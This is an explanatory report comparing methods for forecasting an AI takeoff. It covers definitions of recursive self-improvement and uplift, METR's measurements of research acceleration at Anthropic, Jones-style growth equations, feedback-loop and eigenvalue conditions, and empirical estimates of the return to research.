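# Forecasting AI takeoff: simulation games, formal models and expert elicitation compared

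## What a takeoff forecast has to answer

An AI takeoff is a period in which AI progress speeds up because AI systems do a growing share of AI research. Forecasters try to predict whether such a period will come, when it will begin, and how far AI capabilities will have advanced by the end of it. Nobody has lived through a takeoff, so forecasters don't have a long record of past forecasts and outcomes, as weather services do. Instead, they use games in which people act out possible futures, equations from the economics of growth, and structured questioning of experts.

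The statistician I. J. Good gave the underlying argument its classic form in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1966, also cited as 1965). He imagined a machine that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is an intellectual activity, it could design a better machine than people can, and there would then "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion". Ord (2026) points out in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that the process also has to repeat, with the second machine building a third and so on, a step the argument leaves unstated.

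Good also judged it "more probable than not" that such a machine would arrive within the twentieth century, according to organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good's*. The date was wrong, but the error doesn't affect the argument, because whether a feedback loop can run away doesn't depend on when somebody builds one.

But the argument has a gap. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, object to the word "unquestionably" because machines can go on designing better machines without any explosion if new ideas get harder to find or some input runs short. Suppose the first machine builds a successor that is 20% better, the successor manages 10%, the next one 5%, and the gains keep halving. Every machine improves on its maker, but none is ever 50% better than the first.

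### The vocabulary

Authors in this field use the same words for different things, and some of their disagreements are only about the words.

Recursive self-improvement means that AI systems help make better AI systems, which then help more. A small example is a model that writes part of the code for training its successor, provided the successor can take on a larger part next time. Ord uses the term in this wide sense, which covers everything from cases where humans still do almost all the work to cases where AI does all of it. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* uses it only for an AI that designs its successor with no human involvement. The wide sense suits forecasting better because this feedback can start to affect the pace of research long before AI does all the work.

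"Intelligence explosion" refers to very fast, accelerating growth in AI capability from this loop. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, use it to mean years of advances in months or less. At ten times today's pace, for instance, a year of progress would take about five weeks. Cunningham and colleagues use the term much more strictly, only for models in which capabilities reach infinity in finite time. The meaning of "takeoff" also varies. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, apply it to the period from full automation of coding to superintelligence, which leaves out the earlier acceleration that other authors would count.

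Uplift is the factor by which AI tools multiply what researchers get done. Someone who used to run two experiments a week and now runs three has an uplift of 1.5. Individual researchers' uplift is a poor guide to how much faster their company progresses. In October 2026, staff at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, estimated their own uplift from its best internal model at around 12, according to The Indian Express, while benchmark scores for the company's models had been rising only about 1.9 times as fast as before. Some of the difference probably comes from loose guessing in an informal poll, but some would remain even if staff estimated their uplift perfectly. For example, if coding takes up half of a project's time and AI makes it instantaneous, the project still takes half as long as before.

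Effective compute is physical training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. Compute is the amount of calculation that goes into training or running an AI system, and algorithmic efficiency is the factor by which the compute needed to reach a given level of capability has fallen since a base year. By a simple measure from Cunningham and colleagues, the compute needed to match GPT-2, a 2019 language model, at predicting text fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. On that measure, a 2026 training run with ten times the physical compute of a 2019 run has 7,000 times the effective compute.

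Takeoff forecasts often use two measures of AI capability. A time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that an AI system completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. At the 50% rate, a model with a one-hour horizon succeeds at about half of the tasks that take an expert an hour. The best-known series comes from METR, a Berkeley non-profit that evaluates AI systems. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research organisation Epoch AI, combines many benchmarks into one score per model. GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025, and Epoch AI's September 2026 page "GPT-6 Astra" lists a score of 167 for that newer OpenAI model. Cunningham and colleagues use the ECI in their calibration but warn that both measures have flaws.

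### Four questions inside "how fast?"

People who ask how fast a takeoff would be are usually asking several questions at once. It helps to separate four of them: whether progress accelerates, when the acceleration starts, how much progress happens in how little time, and how companies and governments react.

AI progress can accelerate for more than one reason, including a company buying more chips. METR examined the causes at one company in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), using eleven weeks of access to internal data. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at roughly twice its earlier pace, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR was confident that faster growth in compute did not explain the change, and it guessed, with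 much less confidence, that AI accounted for about 80% of the current speed-up.

Even so, the pace of progress could double once and then hold steady, for example if AI tools made every researcher twice as productive and then stopped improving. Cunningham and colleagues therefore ask about self-sustaining acceleration, in which AI progress keeps speeding up while human labour, compute and other outside inputs stay fixed. That happens only if each gain in AI capability speeds up research more than the growing difficulty of finding new ideas slows it down.

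The starting date of a takeoff is hard to fix, even in retrospect. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) considered whether Anthropic's models of 15 July had crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research. Even with extensive non-public data, the reviewers could say only that this was "plausible". The choice of date also changes the size of the apparent speed-up. *Over eight months of progress in two* gives Anthropic's own estimates, based on the company's version of the ECI. Growth rises by a factor of 1.86 if the break in the trend is placed at the release of Claude Opus 4.5, and by a factor of 4.28 if it is placed one model later, at Opus 4.6.

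Forecasts have a similar problem, because forecasters pick different milestones. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecasts the arrival of a "Superhuman AI Researcher", roughly the point at which a company would rather dismiss all its human researchers than give up its automated ones. A takeoff in the wide sense would be well under way by then. Two forecasters can therefore agree about every event of the next three years and still give start dates for takeoff that are a year or more apart.

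The question closest to the everyday meaning of "fast" is how much progress happens in how much time. A forecast that gives only the amount or only the duration is hard to use. Ten times the ordinary pace for one month produces ten months' worth of ordinary progress, less than the six years' worth produced by twice the pace for three years. Lifland and Kokotajlo's scenario *AI 2027* (2025) goes from automated coding to superintelligence in a single year. When they graded it in February 2026, they found that events were moving at about 65% of the scenario's pace. Continuing at that pace would stretch the takeoff from late 2027 to mid-2029, although they later revised the figure to about 75%.

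Some models produce a curve that reaches infinity on a particular date. Ord is not sure that anybody in the field expects this. The curve may fit much of the growth before some limit makes it fail, and he treats the infinity as a sign that something outside the model has to take over before that date. One possible limit is the time each pass round the loop takes. Chan and colleagues note that training runs can currently last three months or more. Nobody knows how far developers can shorten them or work around them.

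Takeoff is harder to forecast because people's reactions change its course. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a voluntary industry-wide slowdown. The Indian Express reported that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI backed him, while Nvidia's Jensen Huang and President Trump disagreed. Lifland and colleagues explicitly condition their dates on there being no substantial deliberate slowdown. If the forecast alarms governments into imposing one, the superhuman researcher will arrive later than predicted, but that won't make the forecast wrong.

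Companies' reactions also affect what outsiders can learn. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. In a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish argued that publishing what drives the speed-up would risk giving other developers a roadmap. That is a serious reason, but the redactions leave outside forecasters with less evidence when the numbers matter most.

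### Why extending the trend is not enough

The simplest forecast extends a past trend, and its result depends heavily on which period of data it uses. *METR Time Horizons* reports that METR's old estimate had the time horizon doubling every seven months, or growing about 3.3 times a year, while the 2026 update pointed to about ten times a year. From a one-hour horizon, two years of growth at the old rate gives a model that handles eleven-hour tasks, while the new rate gives one that handles hundred-hour tasks, or about two and a half working weeks.

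More data would narrow that gap if the trend had a stable cause, but the cause has already changed at least once. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted several curves to four measures of capability and tested how well each curve predicted data outside the fit. Three of the four showed strong evidence of acceleration. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, drove it. A careful extrapolation from the years before these models would have missed the change, because the earlier data showed no sign of it.

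A takeoff would be a larger change of the same sort. The existing trend reflects what human researchers achieved with a growing supply of compute. Once AI systems do much of the research, the pace depends on how good those systems are, which is what the forecaster was trying to predict. Chan and colleagues estimate that expert-level AI systems, if they cost about as much to run as today's, would give a single leading developer the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers. Such companies now employ thousands, so the existing trend is weak evidence of how fast or slow progress would be with millions.

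Feedback loops are common in other technologies. Better chips, for example, have long powered better tools for designing chips. But Cunningham and colleagues report that steady progress in industries from agriculture to semiconductors has needed an ever-larger research effort. A sceptic can reasonably treat this as the base rate and expect the same of AI. Chan and colleagues reply that AI may differ because it would take over such a large share of the work of producing its own next generation. Much of the dispute is about this difference, and the historical record cannot settle it because it contains no industry in which the product replaced most of its own researchers.

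Forecasters also need to ask what the trend measures. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues that benchmarks favour clear-cut tasks that a machine can grade, while real research is messier. He writes that data from inside OpenAI show the length of task that AI completes with 80% success growing much more slowly between June and October 2026 than extensions of METR's chart would suggest. If he is right, someone could extend the benchmark trend perfectly and still misjudge the speed of AI research. Forecasts can also be too low. According to Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher who follows these questions closely, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. METR's central estimate was about two.

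### Three substitutes for a track record

A tabletop exercise uses role-play to rehearse a situation that has not yet happened. It starts with a scenario, a set of roles (such as the head of an AI company or a national security adviser) and whatever the players know. The players make decisions in turn, and a game master rules on the results. Each session produces a record of choices and consequences, which is one possible history. Chan and colleagues recommend that countries run war games of an intelligence explosion to reduce the risk of conflict. A session does not produce a probability, and the designers or the game master decide how fast the technology advances.

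A formal model starts from quantities such as the number of researchers, the stock of compute and the rate at which new ideas get harder to find. Equations link these quantities so that more capable AI increases research effort, which in turn makes AI more capable. The modeller then works out how the quantities change over time, on paper or by computer. The output may be a condition for acceleration, as in Cunningham and colleagues' work, or a curve with dates. Many modellers also run Monte Carlo simulations, which repeat the calculation thousands of times with inputs drawn from probability distributions, and report the spread of outcomes.

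Expert elicitation builds forecasts from people's judgment. The organisers write questions precise enough to have a definite answer, choose whom to ask, collect probabilities or estimates, and combine them by a stated rule. In some designs, participants see one another's reasons and revise their answers. The result is a probability, or a range of dates with probabilities attached. Elicitation without this structure can produce weak evidence. Anthropic's staff polls, for example, were informal votes on Slack, and METR counted them as very weak evidence partly because people had put so little effort into their answers.

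The methods often answer different questions among the four. Growth equations cover acceleration and how much progress fits into how short a time, but mostly leave out politics. Games are strongest on reactions, and their designers have to assume the rest. Elicitation can in principle cover anything that can be put into words, but experts are typically asked for the year of a milestone, so their answers bear mainly on timing. A model in which AI progress can explode is compatible with a panel's forecast that the milestone is decades away. Good, for example, could have been right about the self-improvement loop even though he was wrong to expect it in the twentieth century.

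### The position in late 2026

Measured progress is fast and, at least at Anthropic, has sped up. The size of the speedup is uncertain. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR's estimate falls to 1.4 times when the analysis includes other companies' models. In September, Cunningham and colleagues published a rough calculation that the feedback loop was too weak for self-sustaining acceleration but getting stronger. Newer models have come out since then, including GPT-6.2 Astra, which Zvi says in *AI #195* matches Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on the ECI. Published views differ widely. Lifland and colleagues now expect the superhuman AI researcher in 2027 unless somebody deliberately slows progress. Zvi, in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, puts the chance of that somewhat under 50%, and Naam thinks the charts behind such dates greatly overstate what AI can do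 in real research.

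## Growth equations for AI that does AI research

Most formal models of AI takeoff build on one equation from growth economics. Charles Jones published it in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth* (1995), as part of a theory in which new ideas get harder and harder to find:

dA/dt = δ · L^λ · A^(1−β)

A is the level of technology. Jones meant the productivity of a whole economy. People who model AI usually take A to be algorithmic efficiency, so that doubling A halves the compute needed for a given capability. dA/dt is how much A rises per unit of time, L is the number of researchers, and δ (delta) is a constant that reflects how productive each researcher is.

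The exponent λ (lambda) accounts for duplicated effort. If λ were 1, twice as many researchers would make twice as much progress. In Jones's theory, λ is at most 1 because people who work at the same time tend to pursue the same ideas and have to coordinate, an effect economists call "stepping on toes". With λ = 0.5, a company needs four times as many researchers to double its progress.

The exponent β (beta) accounts for ideas getting harder to find. Its effect is easier to see after dividing both sides by A, which gives the growth rate:

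growth rate of A = δ · L^λ · A^(−β)

With β = 1 and a constant number of researchers, the growth rate halves each time A doubles. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) gives the example of removing duplicated text from AI training data, which was one of the easy gains and can't be discovered again.

For any positive β, then, growth fades unless L keeps rising. Jones proposed that population growth keeps it rising. As Ord explains, better technology has supported an exponentially growing population, which supplies ever more researchers. On a steady path, the growing number of researchers exactly offsets the growing difficulty of research, and A grows at λ/β times the rate of L. If the number of researchers grows by 4% a year and λ/β is 0.5, technology grows by 2% a year. The ratio λ/β, written r, is the return to research.

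### When AI supplies the researchers

Now suppose that AI can do every research task as well as a person can. The number of researchers then depends on how many copies of the AI a company can run. Ord writes this as L = C · A, where C is the compute available for research. Doubling the efficiency of the AI doubles the number of copies that fit on the same chips. Putting C · A in place of L gives:

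dA/dt = δ · C^λ · A^(1+λ−β)

growth rate of A = δ · C^λ · A^(λ−β)

A higher A now has two opposite effects on the growth rate. It enlarges the workforce, which adds λ to the exponent, and it makes the next idea harder to find, which subtracts β. If λ > β, each gain speeds up the next one. Dividing both sides of this inequality by β gives the condition r > 1.

The table illustrates the condition with three cases in which compute stays fixed and the first doubling of A takes 4.5 months.

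| Regime | λ − β | Length of the first four doublings, in months |
|---|---|---|
| Fading (r < 1) | −0.39 | 4.5, 5.9, 7.7, 10.1 |
| Exponential (r = 1) | 0 | 4.5, 4.5, 4.5, 4.5 |
| Accelerating (r > 1) | 0.39 | 4.5, 3.4, 2.6, 2.0 |

In the fading regime, A keeps rising and could still rise a long way, but each doubling takes longer than the one before.

Extra chips speed up progress without changing the regime. C multiplies the power of A and doesn't change the exponent, so a company that doubles its compute moves faster at once, but its growth rate then fades or rises as it would have before. A burst of fast progress after a large purchase of chips is therefore poor evidence of self-sustaining acceleration.

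Papers define r differently. Ord uses it for the whole exponent, 1+λ−β, rather than the ratio λ/β. With λ = 1 and β = 0.5, his r is 1.5 while the ratio is 2. Under either definition, growth accelerates when r is above 1. Ord also doubts that a simple power of A is the right form for the feedback.

Whether the substitution L = C · A is justified depends on what kind of efficiency A measures. Chan and colleagues consider two cases. If A measures how efficiently a company can run an AI of a given ability, doubling A doubles the number of automated researchers. If A measures how efficiently a company can train an AI of a given ability, a higher A means the same budget buys a better system, and the modeller has to decide how many ordinary researchers that system is worth. Chan and colleagues assume that this number rises in proportion to A, which they call "potentially questionable".

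Tadepalli objects to adding up researchers in this way. If only the total mattered, some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's original GPT models, and that seems implausible. The equation may therefore greatly overstate the value of a million copies of a mediocre system, but it may also understate the value of a small improvement in quality, which could achieve something that no number of extra copies could. Ord calls the model a "labour explosion" and treats it as something of a lower bound, because AI researchers could also work on making their successors more intelligent.

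### Ten times the pace in 17 months

Chan and colleagues use the equation to work out how quickly progress could accelerate after full automation. The paper's 22 authors include the machine-learning pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and senior staff from OpenAI and Anthropic. They take λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, so λ − β = 0.39. Both values are averages of estimates that Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill made for three subfields of AI research.

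Each doubling of A therefore multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or about 1.31, so the next doubling takes about 76% as long. Growth becomes ten times faster after A doubles about 8.5 times (1.31^8.5 ≈ 10), which raises algorithmic efficiency by a factor of about 370.

For the first doubling they use 4.5 months, an estimate of how quickly improvements in software alone currently double training efficiency. The later doublings then take 3.4 months, 2.6 months, 2.0 months and so on. To keep the sum simple, they add up nine full doublings:

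4.5 × (1 − 0.76^9) / (1 − 0.76) ≈ 17 months

The arithmetic is right, but it rests on strong assumptions: that AI does all of the research from the first day, that neither data nor compute for experiments ever limits it, and that the return to research, r, stays constant while efficiency improves 370-fold. Chan and colleagues accept that r must eventually fall below 1 as progress runs into physical limits. They add that economists have tested such equations on growth of a few percent a year, far slower than anything in the example.

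The estimate is more cautious because it makes the simplifying assumption that progress starts at today's pace. The same paper predicts that full automation will replace thousands of human researchers with the equivalent of millions. Under the equation, an increase that large should speed up progress immediately, before the feedback loop completes its first cycle.

The value of λ is also odd. In Jones's theory it can be at most 1, and a λ of 1.40 means that doubling the number of researchers multiplies progress by 2.6, as if people helped one another more than they got in one another's way. This is possibly because compute was growing quickly in the years the estimates cover, so gains that came from chips were attributed to researchers. Chan and colleagues warn that this would make r look too high.

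The ratio of λ to β, r, determines whether growth accelerates, but how quickly it accelerates depends on the difference between them. The size of λ therefore affects the date even if r is right. Suppose r stays at 1.39 but λ is 1, as Jones's theory allows. Then β is 0.72, the difference shrinks to 0.28, and tenfold growth takes about 23 months.

If the shrinking doublings continue for ever, they take only about 19 months in total, at which point A is infinite. So the curve goes from ten times today's pace at 17 months to infinity roughly two months later. Some unmodelled limit might well take over even before month 17.

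### The tasks left to people

The example starts when AI can do all of the research. Before then, the research left to people can hold everything up. In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2017), Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones model work as made up of many tasks that machines take over one by one, and the tasks still left to people limit total output. Tadepalli applies this model to AI research, with compute in place of other machinery.

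If a research project takes 100 days of necessary steps done in sequence, and AI learns to do 90 days' worth of them instantly, the other ten days remain. The project is then ten times faster, and it can't get any faster however good the AI becomes at its share of the work. The result is the same if the tasks run side by side. A team of 100 that used to have ten people on the remaining tasks can now put all 100 on them and get ten times as much done.

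If AI does a share α (alpha) of the work instantly, the greatest possible speed-up is 1/(1−α), which is a factor of two at 50%, ten at 90% and a hundred at 99%. Most of the benefit comes as α approaches 100%, so a company could automate half of its research and see relatively little change in its pace. This limit applies to research effort, and progress may increase by less. With λ = 0.5, ten times the effort gives only about 3.2 times the progress.

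The tenfold limit depends heavily on the assumption that every task is strictly necessary. Researchers can sometimes substitute one task for another, for example by running many more experiments when they lack the judgment to pick the best ones. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), which is 0 when every task is strictly necessary. In Tadepalli's model, the limit becomes 1/(1−α) raised to the power 1/(1−σ). With 90% of tasks automated, the limit is 10 if σ = 0, 100 if σ = 0.5, and about 370 if σ = 0.61, the value he uses. Uncertainty about σ can therefore change a forecaster's estimate of the limit by a factor of dozens.

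Any fixed limit on research effort rules out self-sustaining acceleration. Once research effort reaches ten times its old level and can't rise further, ideas keep getting harder to find and growth fades again. Acceleration can continue only if AI keeps taking over more of the remaining tasks.

Tadepalli builds this into the equations. Every 1% rise in A shrinks the share of tasks that only people can do by μ% (mu), and raises the amount of work that each chip does on automated tasks by η% (eta). The human share never reaches zero. Growth can still accelerate for ever, provided that two conditions hold together:

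λ · η > β

λ · μ > (1 − σ) · β

The upper condition concerns efficiency and reduces to r > 1 when η is 1. The lower condition concerns capability, meaning the range of tasks that AI can do at all. With λ = 1, β = 0.8, η = 1 and σ = 0.5, the efficiency condition holds because 1 is greater than 0.8. The capability condition holds only if μ is above 0.4, so each doubling of A must cut the human share of tasks by about a quarter, for instance from 10% to below 7.6%.

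Wider capability isn't enough by itself, because a fixed stock of chips can do only so much work. Suppose a company has 100 human researchers and its AI systems do the work of another 900. Once AI can do 90% of the tasks, the company already gets the full work of 1,000 researchers. Teaching AI the remaining 10% adds nothing, because it only spreads the same chips over more tasks. More efficient AI would raise the total.

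Full automation is therefore not sufficient for self-sustaining acceleration, because r may be below 1. It isn't strictly necessary either, since people can keep some tasks for ever if those tasks shrink quickly enough, but this depends on μ staying constant. If the last 2% of research turns out to be much harder to automate than the 2% before it, the human share stops shrinking and the limit returns.

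### Adding up the loops

Cunningham and colleagues offer a more general test that works at any level of automation. They describe AI progress as a network of links, such as the link from better algorithms to more capable AI, and measure each link by its elasticity. If 1% more training compute makes an AI 0.5% more capable, with everything else fixed, the elasticity is 0.5. When one quantity is a power of another, the elasticity is the exponent, so λ and 1−β in the Jones equation are both elasticities.

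A loop is a chain of links that leads from algorithmic efficiency back to new improvements in it. Its strength is the product of the elasticities along the chain. Suppose a 1% gain in algorithmic efficiency makes AI 0.5% more capable, and a 1% gain in capability raises the flow of new improvements by 0.8%. The loop then has a strength of 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4. Because the elasticities multiply, one weak link weakens the whole loop, and a link with an elasticity of zero reduces the loop's strength to zero.

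The baseline model has two loops. One is the direct effect of existing technology on the next improvement, which has a strength of 1−β in the Jones equation. The other, called the core feedback loop, runs from algorithms to AI capability and back to algorithms. Acceleration is self-sustaining if the two strengths add up to more than 1.

The threshold is 1 because the growth rate is the flow of new improvements divided by the existing level, A. When A rises by 1%, the growth rate stays the same if the flow also rises by 1%, and increases only if the flow rises by more.

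The condition r > 1 follows as a special case. Under full automation, with compute fixed, 1% more efficiency gives 1% more researchers, and 1% more researchers give λ% more new improvements, so the core loop has a strength of 1 × λ. The direct loop adds 1 − β, which brings the total to λ + 1 − β. This exceeds 1 exactly when λ exceeds β. In the 17-month example, the core loop contributes 1.40 and the direct loop −0.01, for a total of 1.39.

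The general version also covers the years before full automation. Suppose people still do much of the work, so that a 1% rise in A increases total research effort by only 0.5%. The core loop then falls to 0.70, the sum is 0.69, and growth fades. With these numbers, growth breaks even at a response of about 0.72%, which is 1 divided by r, so a higher return to research lets acceleration start at a lower level of automation.

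The test applies only to one moment because the elasticities can change. A shortage of human judgment, experimental compute or high-quality data would weaken the link from capable AI to new algorithms or from algorithms to capable AI. Cunningham and colleagues therefore expect "growth spurts", in which AI speeds up some parts of model development until the other parts limit progress. Suppose training a model requires two processes that each use 50 units of compute, and AI can improve only one of them. A tenfold improvement in that process cuts the total from 100 units to 55. Even if the process needed no compute at all, the total would still be 50, so the gain can never exceed a factor of two. Early in such a spurt, the sum of the loops could be above 1 and growth would accelerate, but only temporarily.

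AI could also accelerate in some abilities without accelerating in others. Only the skills that help with AI research are part of the core loop. Cunningham and colleagues think this narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term than a broad one, and that it would occur mainly in fields where a computer can check the answer, such as programming and mathematics. A company's algorithms could then improve faster and faster while its models' ability to manage a hospital improved at the ordinary rate.

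### Revenue, chips and data

The equations so far hold compute fixed. In reality, more capable AI earns more revenue, and AI companies spend much of it on chips. This adds another feedback loop, because more chips allow larger training runs, which produce more capable AI. The chips also run researchers' experiments and AI systems that do research, which speeds up work on algorithms. Data adds a further loop, because companies can buy it or collect it from a growing number of users, then train better AI on it.

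Economists studied how AI could accelerate growth across the whole economy before they turned to AI companies. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) points out that labour normally limits growth because nobody can turn profits into more workers. Once AI can do people's jobs, the economy can reinvest its output in more AI workers, who produce more output and more ideas, and standard growth models then generally predict explosive growth. A review by Trammell and Korinek puts more weight on automating ordinary production than takeoff forecasts usually do. They conclude that automating production would raise growth dramatically by itself, while automating research would speed up the change but might not cause it alone.

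Cunningham and colleagues allow for both readings, so "output" in their model can mean a country's GDP or one company's revenue. They assume that a 1% rise in output adds 1% to the flow of new chips and data, and that no single loop can sustain acceleration by itself. The condition then has three parts that again must add up to more than 1: the core loop, the loops in which money improves AI through training compute and data, and the loops in which money pays for compute used in research.

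In an invented example, a 1% rise in AI capability increases revenue by 0.6%, while 1% more training compute raises capability by 0.5% and 1% more data raises it by 0.2%. The training and data loops together contribute 0.6 × (0.5 + 0.2) = 0.42. Adding 0.50 from the core loop and 0.15 from research compute gives a total of 1.07. Growth accelerates because the total is above 1, although it would fade if driven by the algorithms alone or the business alone.

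These loops run at different speeds. A company can use a better model in its own research almost immediately, while Chan and colleagues note that better hardware usually takes years of manufacturing and construction. The total determines whether growth eventually accelerates, but not when. A total of 1.07 could produce a visible takeoff within a couple of years if it came mostly from software, but might need decades if it came mostly from chip factories.

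### The eigenvalue test

When several stocks grow at once, it is no longer obvious how to add up the feedback loops, because every stock can affect every other. Better software improves chip design, better chips allow larger software experiments, and both increase revenue. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin, Houlden and Korinek, 2026) solves this problem for any number of linked research sectors. The National Bureau of Economic Research published it as a working paper in April 2026.

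The method starts with a table of elasticities. Each entry is the percentage by which 1% more of one stock increases the flow of additions to another. This invented table has two stocks:

| | Effect of 1% more software | Effect of 1% more chips |
|---|---|---|
| On new software | +0.7% | +0.8% |
| On new chips | +0.2% | +0.7% |

Each stock's effect on itself is only 0.7, so the growth of either software or chips would slow if it depended on that stock alone. If software rises by 2% and chips by 1%, the flow of new software rises by 2 × 0.7 + 1 × 0.8 = 2.2%, and the flow of new chips rises by 2 × 0.2 + 1 × 0.7 = 1.1%. Each flow rises by 1.1 times as much as its stock, so both growth rates go up and the whole system accelerates.

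The factor 1.1 is the table's dominant eigenvalue. The table enlarges both parts of the mixture of 2% and 1% by this factor, so their proportions stay the same. To find this mixture, we can start with any other, say 1% of each, and run it through the table repeatedly. The proportions soon settle at two to one, and from then on each pass multiplies both parts by 1.1. Growth accelerates if the dominant eigenvalue is above 1 and fades if it is below 1. With a single stock, the table has one entry and the test reduces to the sum of loops from before.

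By this test, a little automation in many areas can matter as much as full automation in one. In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, Davidson and colleagues fully automate software research and just 5% of the work in other sectors, and the model reaches infinity within six years. They also find that the conclusion holds even if some tasks are left to people, as long as automation advances quickly enough, which matches Tadepalli's condition on capability.

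These papers overlap too much to count as independent confirmations. Davidson and Korinek also co-wrote the 17-month example, Halperin also worked on the general loop condition, and all the models build on the Jones equation. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, starts from a different equation and still arrives at a closely related threshold. He compares the gain that passes through the loop with the rate at which research gets harder, and calls the ratio a reproduction number, like the number of people one patient infects. A small improvement leads to larger ones when this number is above 1, but its effects die out when the number is below 1.

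Burtsev applies the eigenvalue test to companies that learn from one another. Suppose two labs each have a reproduction number of 0.8, so neither could sustain an acceleration alone. If each lab's advances also feed into the other's research with a strength of 0.3, through published papers, shared software or staff who change jobs, the pair's reproduction number is 1.1. An auditor who inspected each lab separately would miss the self-sustaining acceleration in the industry as a whole.

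His model also includes the delay between an improvement and the better successor it produces. For a given reproduction number, the length of this development cycle limits how fast amplification can happen, however much research a company does. With a reproduction number of 1.2 and a six-month cycle, a small lead can grow by at most 20% every six months. A system that has only just crossed the threshold would look almost exactly like one that hasn't, so a forecaster can't tell from the speed of progress whether a system has crossed it and has to estimate the strength of the links directly.

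## Measuring whether the feedback loop is strong enough

Cunningham and colleagues rearrange the condition for self-sustaining acceleration into three factors that researchers can estimate separately. Their product has to be above 1:

return to research × effect of AI capability on research effort × effect of algorithmic efficiency on AI capability > 1

The return to research is the ratio r from the growth equations. Research effort is a single quantity that combines human researchers, AI systems that do research, and compute for experiments. Epoch AI has data on how capability rises with training compute across many models, and several groups have roughly estimated r. But there is almost no evidence on how much more research a company gets done when its AI becomes slightly more capable.

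### How fast algorithms and research effort grow

On a steady growth path, algorithmic efficiency grows r times as fast as research effort, so dividing the growth rate of efficiency by that of effort gives an estimate of r.

Researchers have to estimate algorithmic efficiency indirectly. They compare models from different years, work out how much of the improvement came from extra training compute, and attribute the rest to better algorithms. The estimate is only as reliable as the compute figures, which are uncertain for models released since 2024.

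Cunningham and colleagues collect widely differing estimates of how fast training efficiency improves. A 2024 estimate is that efficiency triples each year, or doubles every 7.6 months, in pretraining, the stage in which a language model learns to predict large amounts of text. Later estimates for the whole training process are 3.5 times a year and ten times a year, theLATTER equivalent to doubling every 3.6 months. Another study found slower gains in pretraining, of 1.5 times a year for small models and 2.5 times for the largest.

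Research effort has several inputs, so its growth rate is an average of theirs. Cunningham and colleagues weight each input by its share of spending, reasoning that a company trying to minimize costs will spend on each input in proportion to how much a little more of it would add to research effort. Staff numbers at leading AI companies grew by a factor of two to three a year between 2023 and 2025, and the supply of AI chips grows by a factor of about 3.3 a year. Both rates are close to tripling, so the weights make little difference to the average. Research effort roughly triples each year, as does efficiency, which makes r about 1.

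The missing input is inference, the compute companies use to run AI systems, in this case to do research. Cunningham and colleagues found no public data on it. If inference made up 10% of research spending and grew tenfold in a year while everything else tripled, research effort would grow about 3.4-fold and r would fall to 0.9.

### Estimates of the return to research

In *Estimating Idea Production*, Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024) made an early attempt to estimate r for several kinds of software. Their best data come from Stockfish, an open-source chess program. They converted 255 measurements of its playing strength between 2013 and 2024 into gains in efficiency, and measured research effort by the number of tests its developers completed per day. They estimated r at 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15. At that value, progress would fade under full automation, but the data can't rule out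 a value of 1 or more.

Simple division can give a badly wrong estimate of r, as the same data show. Stockfish's efficiency grew by 55% a year and testing by 23%, which would put r at 2.4, almost three times the more careful estimate. Division works only when growth is steady, and Stockfish's progress jumped suddenly in 2020, when it began to use a small neural network to judge positions. Cunningham and colleagues use this kind of division to get the r of 1 in their calibration. They defend it by pointing out that algorithmic progress in AI has been fairly smooth. That is a reasonable defence for past data, but progress would stop being smooth in a takeoff.

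For four other fields, Erdil and colleagues had only the average pace of improvement over a period and a count of people who had published on the subject. They started with a wide range for r, from about 0.03 to 37.5, and narrowed it using that single observation.

| Field | Period | Efficiency doubled every | Estimate of r | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer vision | 2012–2022 | 9 months | 1.44 | 0.82–2.42 |
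| Reinforcement learning | 2015–2019 | 11 months | 1.58 | 0.46–3.67 |
| SAT solvers | 1997–2018 | 2 years | 3.54 | 1.28–6.90 |
| Linear programming | 1998–2018 | 6.3 years | 1.08 | 0.25–3.10 |

SAT solvers are programs that check whether a logical formula can be true, and linear programming finds the best plan under a set of constraints. Neither has much to do with modern AI. The reinforcement learning figure measures how much data, rather than compute, a system needs to learn by trial and error. Computer vision is the closest match, and its range is consistent with both fading and accelerating growth.

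These ranges also depend on the assumption that the number of published authors is the right measure of research effort. A narrower count, such as the number of specialists in one technique, usually grows faster because it starts from fewer people, and faster growth in effort gives a lower estimate of r. Erdil and colleagues say they had too little data to test one measure against another.

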